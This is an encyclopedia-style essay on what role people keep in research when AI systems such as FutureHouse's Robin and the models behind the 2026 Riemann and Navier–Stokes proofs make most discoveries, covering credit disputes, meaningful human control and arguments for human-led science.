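# Human agency in science and invention when AI systems make most of the discoveries

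## What discovery, innovation and agency mean here

Human agency in science and invention is the part people play in producing new knowledge and technology, understanding it, and deciding what it is for. The subject has become urgent because AI systems can now do much of the producing, but attempts to automate the whole research cycle predate these systems. By 2010, a group based mainly at Aberystwyth University in Wales had built Adam, a "robot scientist" that generated hypotheses about yeast, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and interpreted the data. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, credit Adam with identifying twelve genes responsible for catalysing particular reactions in yeast metabolism.

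Newer systems are built on large language models, and their builders want them to study far more than yeast. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the term "AI scientist" for an autonomous or semi-autonomous agent that can generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research from end to end with minimal human supervision. If such systems come to produce most new theorems, drugs, materials and inventions, people may no longer make the discoveries, understand them or choose what to look for. People could lose one of these roles without losing the others, and much of the disagreement about the future of research comes from treating the three as one.

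### An eye drug from an AI system

Robin, a system from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, coordinates several AI agents: two search the scientific literature and one, named Finch, analyses experimental data. Researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed.

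Robin's agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top proposal was to help cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of tissue at the back of the eye, engulf and clear away waste, a process called phagocytosis. After searching about 400 more papers, Robin listed thirty existing drugs that might do this and ranked them too. Staff tested the top five in the laboratory. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called rho kinase, raised phagocytosis in cultured cells. Robin then proposed an RNA-sequencing experiment to find out why. Finch's analysis of the data showed a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. A second round, with ten more drugs, identified ripasudil, another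 rho kinase inhibitor, which Japan had already approved for glaucoma. Finch put its effect at 7.5 times the level in control cells, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75 times.

In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write that people executed the physical experiments, while "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". That division looks less clear in the preprint by Ghareeb and colleagues. People chose the disease. Robin had specified that the test cells should engulf fragments of photoreceptor cells, but the scientists used fluorescent beads instead because beads were available. The scientists also told Finch what type of analysis to run, and Ghareeb and colleagues concede that Finch depends heavily on prompts from experts in the field.

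*Nature* published the work in May 2026. According to the accompanying press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), any resulting treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Regulators and doctors would then decide whether ripasudil reaches patients with this disease. So it is not obvious where human agency lies in this case, or how much of it there is.

### The steps of innovation

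It helps to split innovation into steps and ask who holds each one.

| Step | What it settles | Who did it for ripasudil |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Which problem deserves the effort | People chose the disease; Robin selected the mechanism to target |
| Forming a hypothesis | What might be true, or might work | Robin |
| Testing | What happens when someone tries it | People, working from Robin's outline and changing one material |
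| Verifying | Whether the result holds up by accepted methods | Finch, alongside a human analysis; clinical trials still to come |
| Explaining | Why the result holds | Robin and Finch offered a partial account, which needs more work |
| Inventing an application | What the finding is good for | Robin suggested a new use for a glaucoma drug |
| Deciding on its use | Whether anyone should act on it | Nobody yet; regulators, doctors and patients would |

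The steps overlap, and real projects go back and forth between them. But the table allows for a field in which a machine is the *primary discoverer*, meaning the source of most new results, while people still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

The research steps left to people vary between AI systems and are changing. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah sort AI scientist systems by the stages of research they cover. They rate Robin as fully covering hypothesis generation but not paper writing or peer review, whereas the first version of The AI Scientist, a computer science system, covers all three. Even laboratory testing is becoming partly automated. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports on a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that links hypothesis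 and experiment in a closed loop to study brewer's yeast. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the system generated 1,933 candidate hypotheses from about 60,000 recorded relationships, and robots then handled the liquids, grew the cells and took the samples. People selected which hypotheses to test, did some of the physical work and set the boundaries of the research.

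Medicine shows the same split at a later stage. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) concerns a drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. The company says its AI tools identified the biological target and designed the molecule. A professor at Peking Union Medical College Hospital leads the trial, which is to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks of treatment. This is the company's account of its own product. The label "discovered by AI" is also loose because, as the news site AIAIAI.FYI points out in its *AI drug pipeline tracker*, nobody has agreed how many steps a machine must perform before a drug earns it. The tracker lists no such drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026.

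Part of the reason is that generating ideas is getting easier faster than testing them is. Tomašev and colleagues expect that generating a hypothesis will take almost no resources, while laboratories, rare materials and trial volunteers will stay scarce. They therefore expect faster progress in fields where a computer can do the checking. Mathematics is the clearest example, and the mathematical results produced by, or claimed for, AI systems in 2026 are the main real-world case for the questions that follow.

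Verifying and explaining have separate rows because a result can be verified without anyone being able to explain it. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s that four colours suffice for any map, a computer checked more cases than any person could survey. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, recall that mathematicians argued over whether this counted as proving the theorem or merely showing it to be true. They suggest that the proof won acceptance partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. They call a result *verified* once accepted methods have confirmed it, and *understood* once members of the human community can also explain, defend and contest it. A machine-made proof may have no strategy that any person grasps, in which case it can be verified but not understood.

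### Four parts of agency

Steps describe the work. Agency describes what people have in it, and it has four parts that matter here.

*Contribution* means doing work without which a result would not exist, or not in the same form. The bench scientists contributed to the ripasudil finding because without them no drug would have been tested on cells. *Understanding* is a community's ability to explain, challenge and extend a result without relying on the system that produced it. *Direction* is the authority of accountable people to decide which questions to pursue, what findings mean and how to use them. *Participation* is taking part in inquiry as an activity that people value for itself, whether or not their work was necessary for the result.

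A person can lose the chance to contribute a discovery and still understand it, choose what to work on and do the work, and any of the other three can be lost in the same way. Suppose a mathematician spends a year on a conjecture and proves it a week after an AI system has published a proof. She understands the theorem, she chose the problem herself, and she got to do the mathematics. But she has lost the contribution, because the theorem would now exist without her.

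People have run studies and decided on treatments without being able to explain fully why the treatments worked. Heidari and Mohseni mention general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and lithium, which psychiatrists still use without one.

Direction is the part of agency that employees most often lack. A chemist may work through a list of compounds ranked by someone else's software, for a company that has already decided what the product will be. Her skill affects the result, she can explain every reaction, and she may love the work, but she has no say in what the work is for.

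People could also lose only participation. For example, a panel of senior biologists might correct machine-written research plans. Their corrections change the results, they follow the reasoning, and they can refuse a project, so they do very well by the first three measures. But none of them does experiments or pursues puzzles any more, which is what drew them into biology.

### Whose agency

These examples concern individuals, and the answer can change with the size of the group. One researcher who never learns to analyse cell-sorting data loses little if colleagues can do it. The loss is more serious if nobody in the profession can, because then nobody is able to notice that one analysis gives 7.5 and another 1.75. *Capability retention*, which is mostly a property of professions, means that a community keeps the skills to do and check research without a particular AI system.

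Gains for individual scientists can come with losses for the group. Heidari and Mohseni cite research linking AI use to a narrower range of topics across science. A scientist who asks an AI system for a promising question may well get a better one than she would have found alone. But if everyone in her field asks the same system, some questions may go unstudied.

Agency means something different for the public. Heidari and Mohseni give researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. They give "stakeholders", meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, authority over goals, priorities and uses. They admit that the boundary blurs. For instance, how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. They also grant that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people concerned. This makes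 it harder to defend human direction in general, because a patients' group that could commission research from a machine might gain the power to direct research just as a profession loses it.

### Being present and being in control

Nature Asia reports that both teams behind the *Nature* papers of May 2026 (the other was Google DeepMind's, with Co-Scientist) stressed that a scientist would always be "in the loop". That only means that a person is present. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) identify the difficulty as how people can stay meaningfully engaged with discovery systems whose workings are becoming harder to see.

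The most developed account of the difference comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats had widely agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but not on what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and proposed from the start that the idea should apply beyond weapons.

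They first explain why presence is not enough. A person who only presses a button when a light comes on is part of the process and even causes its outcome, but has too little information and too few options to control it. Someone with real causal influence can also fall short if they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or misjudge what the system can do. Ripasudil is a mild example. The five drugs the scientists "selected" for the first round were the top five in Robin's ranking. The scientists may have weighed all thirty and agreed with the order, or they may have just taken the top of the list. As Heidari and Mohseni observe, an outsider cannot tell whether a person actually chose a hypothesis that an AI system had ranked first.

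Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for control. One, which they call *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. They illustrate it with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and seemed to do so perfectly. It was actually detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

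The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects. That person need not be operating the system at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the time of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving.

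How does Robin fare? On human reasons it passes in part. Its output follows the choice of disease, and Ghareeb and colleagues obtained hypotheses for ten other diseases by changing the input. Within a disease, the ranking of drugs rested on scientific rationale, pharmacological profile and the methods of the supporting studies. Price and ease of use do not appear among those criteria, so if they matter, somebody reviewing the list has to bring them in. On facts the record is mixed too. Finch and the human analyst agreed that ripasudil helps, but Finch's figure was more than four times as large, and a decision to pay for a trial could turn on the size of the effect. (The human figure is not automatically the right one. Analysts make judgement calls when they sort cells in this kind of data, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that human scientists differ in theirs.)

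The tracing condition seems better met, at least inside the laboratory. The people who built Robin knew that Finch's results vary between runs on identical data, so they had it repeat analyses. They also compared its work with human analysis and put their names to the paper. The danger arises later, when other people rely on the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that opens when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same gap could open in medicine. The builders of a research system could know how unreliable an analysis is but assume that doctors will judge the drug for themselves, while the doctors accept responsibility for their prescriptions but trust the analysis without checking it. Many people would be involved, but none would both understand the system's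 limits and accept responsibility for the outcome, as the condition requires.

Someone who sets the rules for a system in advance, and understands it well enough to answer for the outcome, may also have more control in this sense than the person watching the screen. This is important for research that runs faster than anyone can follow. But control does not make the aims good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. A company could likewise have perfect control of a system that finds profitable drugs of little use to anyone. The two conditions don't determine whether the right people hold that control, which is a question about direction.

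### The strong assumption

So far, people have kept a role in discovery partly because their work was needed. Robin could not pipette, and someone had to double-check the 7.5 figure. An argument for human agency that rests on such facts will weaken each time the systems improve.

Heidari and Mohseni therefore adopt what they call a deliberately strong assumption, that in the central work of research AI makes fewer errors than people do, shows less bias and gets more done with the same effort. Robin, as its makers described it in 2025, falls far short of this, and a system that outperforms mathematicians may still be of modest use in a hospital. Heidari and Mohseni make the assumption for the sake of argument, to see which reasons for human involvement would still hold. The argument that people catch the machine's mistakes becomes much weaker if people make more mistakes than the machine does,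 but the argument that people should decide what medicine is for is unaffected.

The assumption that AI systems make most of the discoveries covers only their competence, so it leaves open what research should pursue and who should decide. A system can be better than people at research without sharing human values. If one were the best in the world at finding drugs that help retinal cells clear waste, we still wouldn't know whether blindness should get laboratory time before malaria, or whether the system would act on our answer. Heidari and Mohseni leave open whether AI will act on human values, and add that even a perfect forecast of what people value would not settle what they should pursue, because communities form their aims and make them legitimate through a process of their own. The scarcity that Tomašev and colleagues describe makes the question more pressing. However good the hypotheses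 become, somebody still has to allocate the laboratories and the patients, and superior research skill does not by itself confer the right to do so.

There are four main views on what should or will happen. Some people want humans to keep leading research, with a two-part test for what to delegate. Others would let machines make the discoveries while people govern the aims of research. A third group thinks taking part in research is worthwhile even when machines do it better. The fourth and most pessimistic group expects competition to push people out unless someone slows AI down. These groups disagree about whether people can understand what machines discover, direct research they no longer carry out, and keep doing useful research themselves.

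## Mathematics in 2026 and the dispute over who made the discoveries

AI systems have come closer to being the primary discoverer in mathematics than in any other field. Between May and November 2026, AI companies and mathematicians using their models announced answers to a series of famous open questions. Two were Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Mathematicians are almost certain that some of the answers are correct but have barely begun to examine others. People also did much more of the work in some cases than in others.

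| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system | What people did | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture | An OpenAI model | Ran a routine evaluation | Widely reported as disproved |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable (Anthropic) | Levent Alpöge used the model and announced the result | Widely reported as disproved |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, version with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the target and paid for the computing; the rest is in dispute | Has a computer-checked proof, but less trust than the Riemann result |
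| 6 October | 722 papers on many problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Gave the model about 4,000 problems | Computer-checked proofs for just under half; OpenAI has retracted some papers |
| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture proved in all dimensions; Exponential Time Hypothesis disproved | An OpenAI model | Published the output for experts to interpret | Claims under examination |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased version of Claude (Anthropic) | Alpöge chose the approach and steered | Computer-checked by several groups; prize undecided |

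### The results and how far to trust them

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that her colleagues had expected him to be right. In May an OpenAI model showed he was wrong. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, the disproof came from a routine evaluation of the model, and OpenAI says the model worked autonomously.

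The Jacobian conjecture is about functions built from polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant can be used to test whether such a function is reversible near each point. The conjecture says that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function will undo the original. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* credits the counterexample to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, whereas Pagel simply writes that Alpöge disproved the conjecture. A counterexample of this kind is fairly easy to trust because other people can repeat the calculation.

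The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. Proving any one of the four claims in the official statement would qualify for the prize, and two of them allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that blow-up can occur with such a force. The proof took 88 hours, with thousands of AI agents working in parallel, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

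OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check formal proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team later found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match, though the team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code does solve the problem. *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize. In December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reported that researchers were still less confident in this proof than in the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have since claimed a stronger result, blow-up without any outside force.

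The release of 6 October was much larger. Hindustan Times counts 722 papers, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups of results after giving its model about 4,000 problems. One paper contained a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that this result would have won a human an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already retracted some of the 722 papers because of mistakes.

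On 26 October OpenAI announced two more results and published the model's output for both. The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning a thin needle around while sweeping out as little area as possible. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number of dimensions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a standard type of logic puzzle, and OpenAI says the hypothesis is false. OpenAI also announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem, but withheld the text. A month later Pagel still called the Exponential Time Hypothesis result a claim, which was more cautious than her wording for the results of May and July.

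On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code on his own website, saying that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, all the points where this function equals zero lie on one straight line, apart from a well-understood set. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

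Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked both in a day. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers also verified the exported proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The volunteers declared "full confidence" that Alpöge's proof was correct.

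Later checks have strengthened that verdict. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors in the shortened version. It also reports that Alpöge had been joking about a written proof of 250,000 pages, a figure that some newspapers still repeat. The Clay Institute has not yet decided on the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so even a correct proof could not have won yet.

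### Counting the famous problems

Pagel tried to measure how unusual the year was. Using Wikipedia's page of unsolved mathematics problems, and with Claude's help, she plotted how many famous problems were solved each year since 2015 and how many of the solutions involved a large language model. She found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none involving AI, and thirteen in 2026, all involving AI. Ten of the thirteen were on Wikipedia's list, and the other three were claims it did not yet include.

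There are several reasons to be careful with Pagel's count. It relies on Wikipedia's volunteer editors to decide what counts as famous. Her total for 2026 includes claims that mathematicians have not accepted, and the results she describes include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, a physics proposal that will need a different sort of test. Her rule also seems looser for AI than for people. International Business Times mentions a paper, written entirely by humans, that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's and also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It cannot be among Pagel's thirteen, since all of those used AI. For earlier years her chart records only stated uses of AI, so it would miss a mathematician who consulted a model in 2025 and didn't mention it. The assistant that helped with the counting is also one of the systems that the count makes look good.

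None of this fully explains the jump. Without the three unlisted claims there are still ten solutions, and if half of the thirteen were wrong, the total would still be about double the usual number.

The more serious limit is that the count leaves out questions that nobody puts on a list, on which mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year. AI companies go after famous problems because a solution brings publicity (Hindustan Times calls it an unusual form of marketing). Pagel's figures therefore support the claim that AI systems were the primary discoverers of answers to famous problems in 2026, but they don't show who or what produced most of the year's theorems.

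### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on fluids before OpenAI's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) gives Buckmaster's account. They worked together privately for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and Buckmaster paid for the computing himself. They built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach, and by 15 August they had proved blow-up with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity and are a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster thought the machine-written proof was "the most horrendous" he had seen. They confirmed it in Lean a week later and planned to rewrite it.

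On 3 September Alpöge told Buckmaster of a rumour that Anthropic had solved an important problem. Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the work was personal and had nothing to do with Anthropic. Three days later he spoke to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads mathematical research at OpenAI, and learned that the company had a proof for Navier–Stokes with an outside force. He recognised the approach and, according to The Insider's *Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?*, knew of almost nobody else who was working on it.

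Buckmaster says that OpenAI's staff first told him that the model had received only the problem statement and that people had done very little. Later in the conversation, he learned that a whole team had been involved and that the models had worked on easier problems first, including some about the Euler equations. He also says OpenAI eventually admitted that the work began after news of his success with Alpöge reached the company.

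They then disagreed over whose names should go on the paper. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports Buckmaster's claim that Bubeck gave him two options. OpenAI could publish its result the next day, or Buckmaster could write up OpenAI's proof himself, provided that Alpöge, who worked for a competitor, was not an author. Buckmaster says that when he refused, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Bubeck denies asking for Alpöge's removal and called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Both sides published on 8 September, Buckmaster and Alpöge a few hours before OpenAI.

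Credit depends mostly on whether the model learned from the pair's drafts, all of which they had loaded into Codex. OpenAI says it did not access their user data to obtain the result. It also says that de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. Clubic notes that OpenAI trains on the content of individual Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data, and he does not accuse the company of theft.

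The two sides' accounts of the timing are close. OpenAI says that it turned its model on the Millennium problems, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Even a vague rumour helps in mathematics, since it suggests that a problem thought hopeless is within reach. The similarity of the route is weaker evidence than it first seems. The prize statement explicitly mentions outside forces, and a model could have drawn on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work to find the same route without seeing anybody's drafts. But outsiders cannot check this, because only OpenAI knows what went into the training.

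### One mathematician for six weeks, thousands of agents for 88 hours

The Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof both came from unreleased models, but people contributed to them in different ways. Alpöge's contribution is easier to identify because he supplied a mathematical idea.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a simpler setting, in which polynomials stand in for whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove it. The aim is to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero at every solution and is so flat there that each solution counts as a zero many times over. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of solutions. Checking that the function is flat requires differentiating it, and the method fails for the original hypothesis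 because nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way.

Alpöge says that he replaced this step with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Pagel says that in such work the mathematician frames the question and directs the AI agents, which propose strategies, split the problem into smaller claims, try to prove them in parallel and drop the attempts that make no progress. Alpöge writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

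Without Alpöge, this particular proof, built on this idea, probably would not have appeared in November. Another might have followed before long, since OpenAI's October release already contained progress on the same problem. Alpöge therefore contributed at least to the form of the result, but it is harder to show that there would have been no result at all without him.

The people at OpenAI acted more like research directors. They picked the target and committed the computing power. If their first description to Buckmaster was accurate, that was most of what they did. If his later understanding is right, they also prepared the models with a series of easier problems, as a supervisor might for a student. That preparation could have determined whether the models succeeded, but it is not the same as having the idea that makes a proof work. Directing the work in this way also seems to have left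 the company with a limited grasp of its own result. When Hansen's team reported the mismatch, OpenAI replied that its models had possibly found two distinct proofs.

Observers have given credit accordingly, though not very consistently. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on "this achievement". Forshaw (2026) is titled *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, but its summary describes an employee "using an AI tool". Press reports on Navier–Stokes mostly credit a model. Credit differs partly because the humans played different roles, but it must also matter that Alpöge announced his result on a personal website, as a mathematician, while OpenAI was advertising what its model could do.

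### The case that people are still the discoverers

One could reply that all these reports exaggerate what the machines did. People posed all of the famous problems, including Riemann's in 1859 and Erdős's in 1946, and generations of mathematicians worked out why the answers would matter. A computer can produce true statements endlessly, but most of them are worthless, and these proofs were valuable because people already wanted them.

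People also built the systems. Over the summer of 2026 OpenAI claimed ten mathematical advances by its Astra model, including an improvement to a bound on sphere packing that had stood since 1978. It put the cost at about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Clubic notes that this figure excludes the cost of training the model and the researchers' work.

People also wrote the mathematics that the models learned from. Claude's argument derives from Stepanov's, and OpenAI's proof follows an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa pioneered. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof relied on a statement that human experts had written and vetted. Mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration, a text on the risks of AI for their field, complain that AI developers don't always acknowledge the earlier human work behind their proofs.

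Mathematicians' past response to computers is a reason for optimism. Understanding AI cites Jordan Ellenberg's argument in *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014) that mathematicians stopped counting many calculations as research once computers took them over, and moved on to problems that computers couldn't solve.

All of this shows that people contributed, but not that they made the discoveries. Nobody says that Riemann proved the Riemann hypothesis, though he posed it. When a doctoral student proves a theorem, mathematicians say that she discovered the proof, even though her supervisor chose the problem, other people wrote her textbooks, and a university paid for the work. By the same standard, the model that found OpenAI's proof discovered it. Anyone who wants to credit people instead needs a reason to treat the model differently from the student. Ellenberg's argument also depends on there being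 a next class of problems that machines can't solve, and Alpöge's experience with Claude suggests that a machine can overtake a mathematician in the middle of a single project.

### Whether AI lacks something that discovery requires

Perhaps the student has an ability that the model lacks. A mathematician with 45 years' experience makes a similar argument in Nautilus, citing compressed sensing. This mid-2000s technique lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer scans than anyone had thought necessary, which shortens patients' time in the machine. Its inventors combined several areas of mathematics and developed new ones. Most importantly, they asked the right questions, which the mathematician believes current AI models could not have done.

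The results of 2026 do not refute this, since people had posed all the famous problems beforehand. But the results were a poor test of it, because the companies mostly chose problems that mathematicians already recognised. That choice made sense because, as Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) observes, solving an open problem is a straightforward way to convince people who doubt that AI can do research-level mathematics. The same post warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

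Some evidence already supports that warning. A system that splits a hard problem into smaller claims has to decide which claims are worth proving, which is a modest form of asking questions. Robin likewise chose which mechanism of the eye disease to investigate. For exposition, Rubinstein has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a first account of the ideas in the Riemann proof. There is less evidence on theories. The Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed a theory of quantum gravity over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra, but it is only a candidate, and he was involved throughout. No AI system has yet asked a question of its own that went on to occupy a whole field. If that remains true, people will keep an important role in asking questions, though someone or something else may find most of the answers.

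Another version of the argument is that discovering something means understanding it, and that a language model understands nothing. On this view the Riemann proof has no discoverer yet, because a machine wouldn't count and, as the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard notes, no human fully understands it. This is a coherent way to use the word, but it seems strange to insist that nobody has discovered a result that mathematicians can build on. They had already proved many theorems on the condition that the hypothesis or its generalised version was true, and a verified proof removes that condition whether or not anyone understands it.

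### Credit spread over many contributors

In *Decentring the discoverer* (*Synthese*, 2022), the philosophers Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi propose that collectives make discoveries, and that these collectives can include machines as well as people. The members contribute different things of different importance, so who deserves credit, and how much, depends on the details of each contribution. Clark and Khosrowi think it is a mistake to look for a single discoverer, and they criticise theories that hold one agent responsible for all of a discovery, or for the important part. Such theories struggle when an AI system is involved, and Clark and Khosrowi argue that they struggle with human science for similar reasons.

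This fits the Riemann case better than either of Forshaw's descriptions. The collective would include Riemann and Stepanov, Alpöge and Claude, the people who trained Claude, and the volunteers behind Mathlib. It would even include some people at OpenAI, whose choice of problems Alpöge praises for its "good taste" and whose earlier work, he writes, showed him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". This account doesn't require deciding whether Claude is more like a student or a telescope. It also makes the Clay Institute's difficulty easier to understand, because a prize needs a recipient and a description of who did what doesn't settle who should receive it.

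Navier–Stokes is a harder test of Clark and Khosrowi's view, because dividing credit by contribution requires knowing what each party contributed. If the drafts in Codex helped to train OpenAI's model, Buckmaster and Alpöge are part of the collective behind its proof. Otherwise, they contributed mainly through a rumour about them. Only OpenAI has the information needed to settle this.

But a person can have much credit without much agency, or the reverse. Stepanov deserves some credit for the Riemann proof, but he did nothing in 2026 to bring it about. The many thousands of mathematicians whose papers trained the models together contributed nearly everything to the proofs. Yet if any one of them had never written a word, the proofs would almost certainly be the same, so by that test most of them contributed nothing individually.

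If Buckmaster's drafts did improve OpenAI's model, he helped to produce a proof he didn't know about, for a company he wasn't working with, which published it on the same day as his own results. His share of the credit might be large, but he would have had no agency, since he never decided to take part and could not have changed the outcome.

So spreading the credit more fairly does not give people their agency back. To have agency, a person has to make choices that affect the result and know what those choices are for. Alpöge did this when he decided to look for a substitute for Stepanov's method, even if he later lost track of the argument. The OpenAI team also did it when they chose their target, though they mainly set the direction. Someone who adds one problem to a list of 4,000 has much less agency. These opportunities are not open to everyone. Alpöge worked with a version of Claude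 that Anthropic had not released, whereas Buckmaster had paid for his own computing and spent about a year on a problem before a company with thousands of agents took up a related one. As rumours of OpenAI's October release spread, other mathematicians hurried to publish their AI-assisted work so that the company would not publish first.

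## The case for keeping research led by people

The mathematicians who hurried to publish before OpenAI were trying to contribute while they still could. Heidari and Mohseni defend human-led research for reasons that would still apply if AI made the discoveries first. They ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It might supply a vaccine against a new virus or a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture. They think people should use the answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared, and people would still have to decide what to ask it.

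### The argument from understanding

Heidari and Mohseni start from the premise that science has many uses, including prediction and control, but that one of its aims is indispensable: lasting, collective human understanding of the world, in service of human ends and values.

Understanding is more than knowledge. A person can know something by taking an expert's word for it, but to understand it she has to grasp the explanation herself. Understanding is collective because no one needs to understand everything, as long as the members of a community hold the understanding between them and can check and contest it. For it to last, each generation has to pass on the ability to understand, because storing the results is not enough. And people's goals and values have to determine which understanding is worth having, since the facts alone do not.

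An archive of correct results that nobody can explain therefore fails to meet this aim, however useful the results are. If AI systems took over research because they were better at producing results, the archive could grow while people became less able to explain or challenge the results, or to redirect the research. Heidari and Mohseni conclude that research should stay human-led even when AI is better at it, and that people may use AI wherever it does not erode their understanding or their control over the aims of research.

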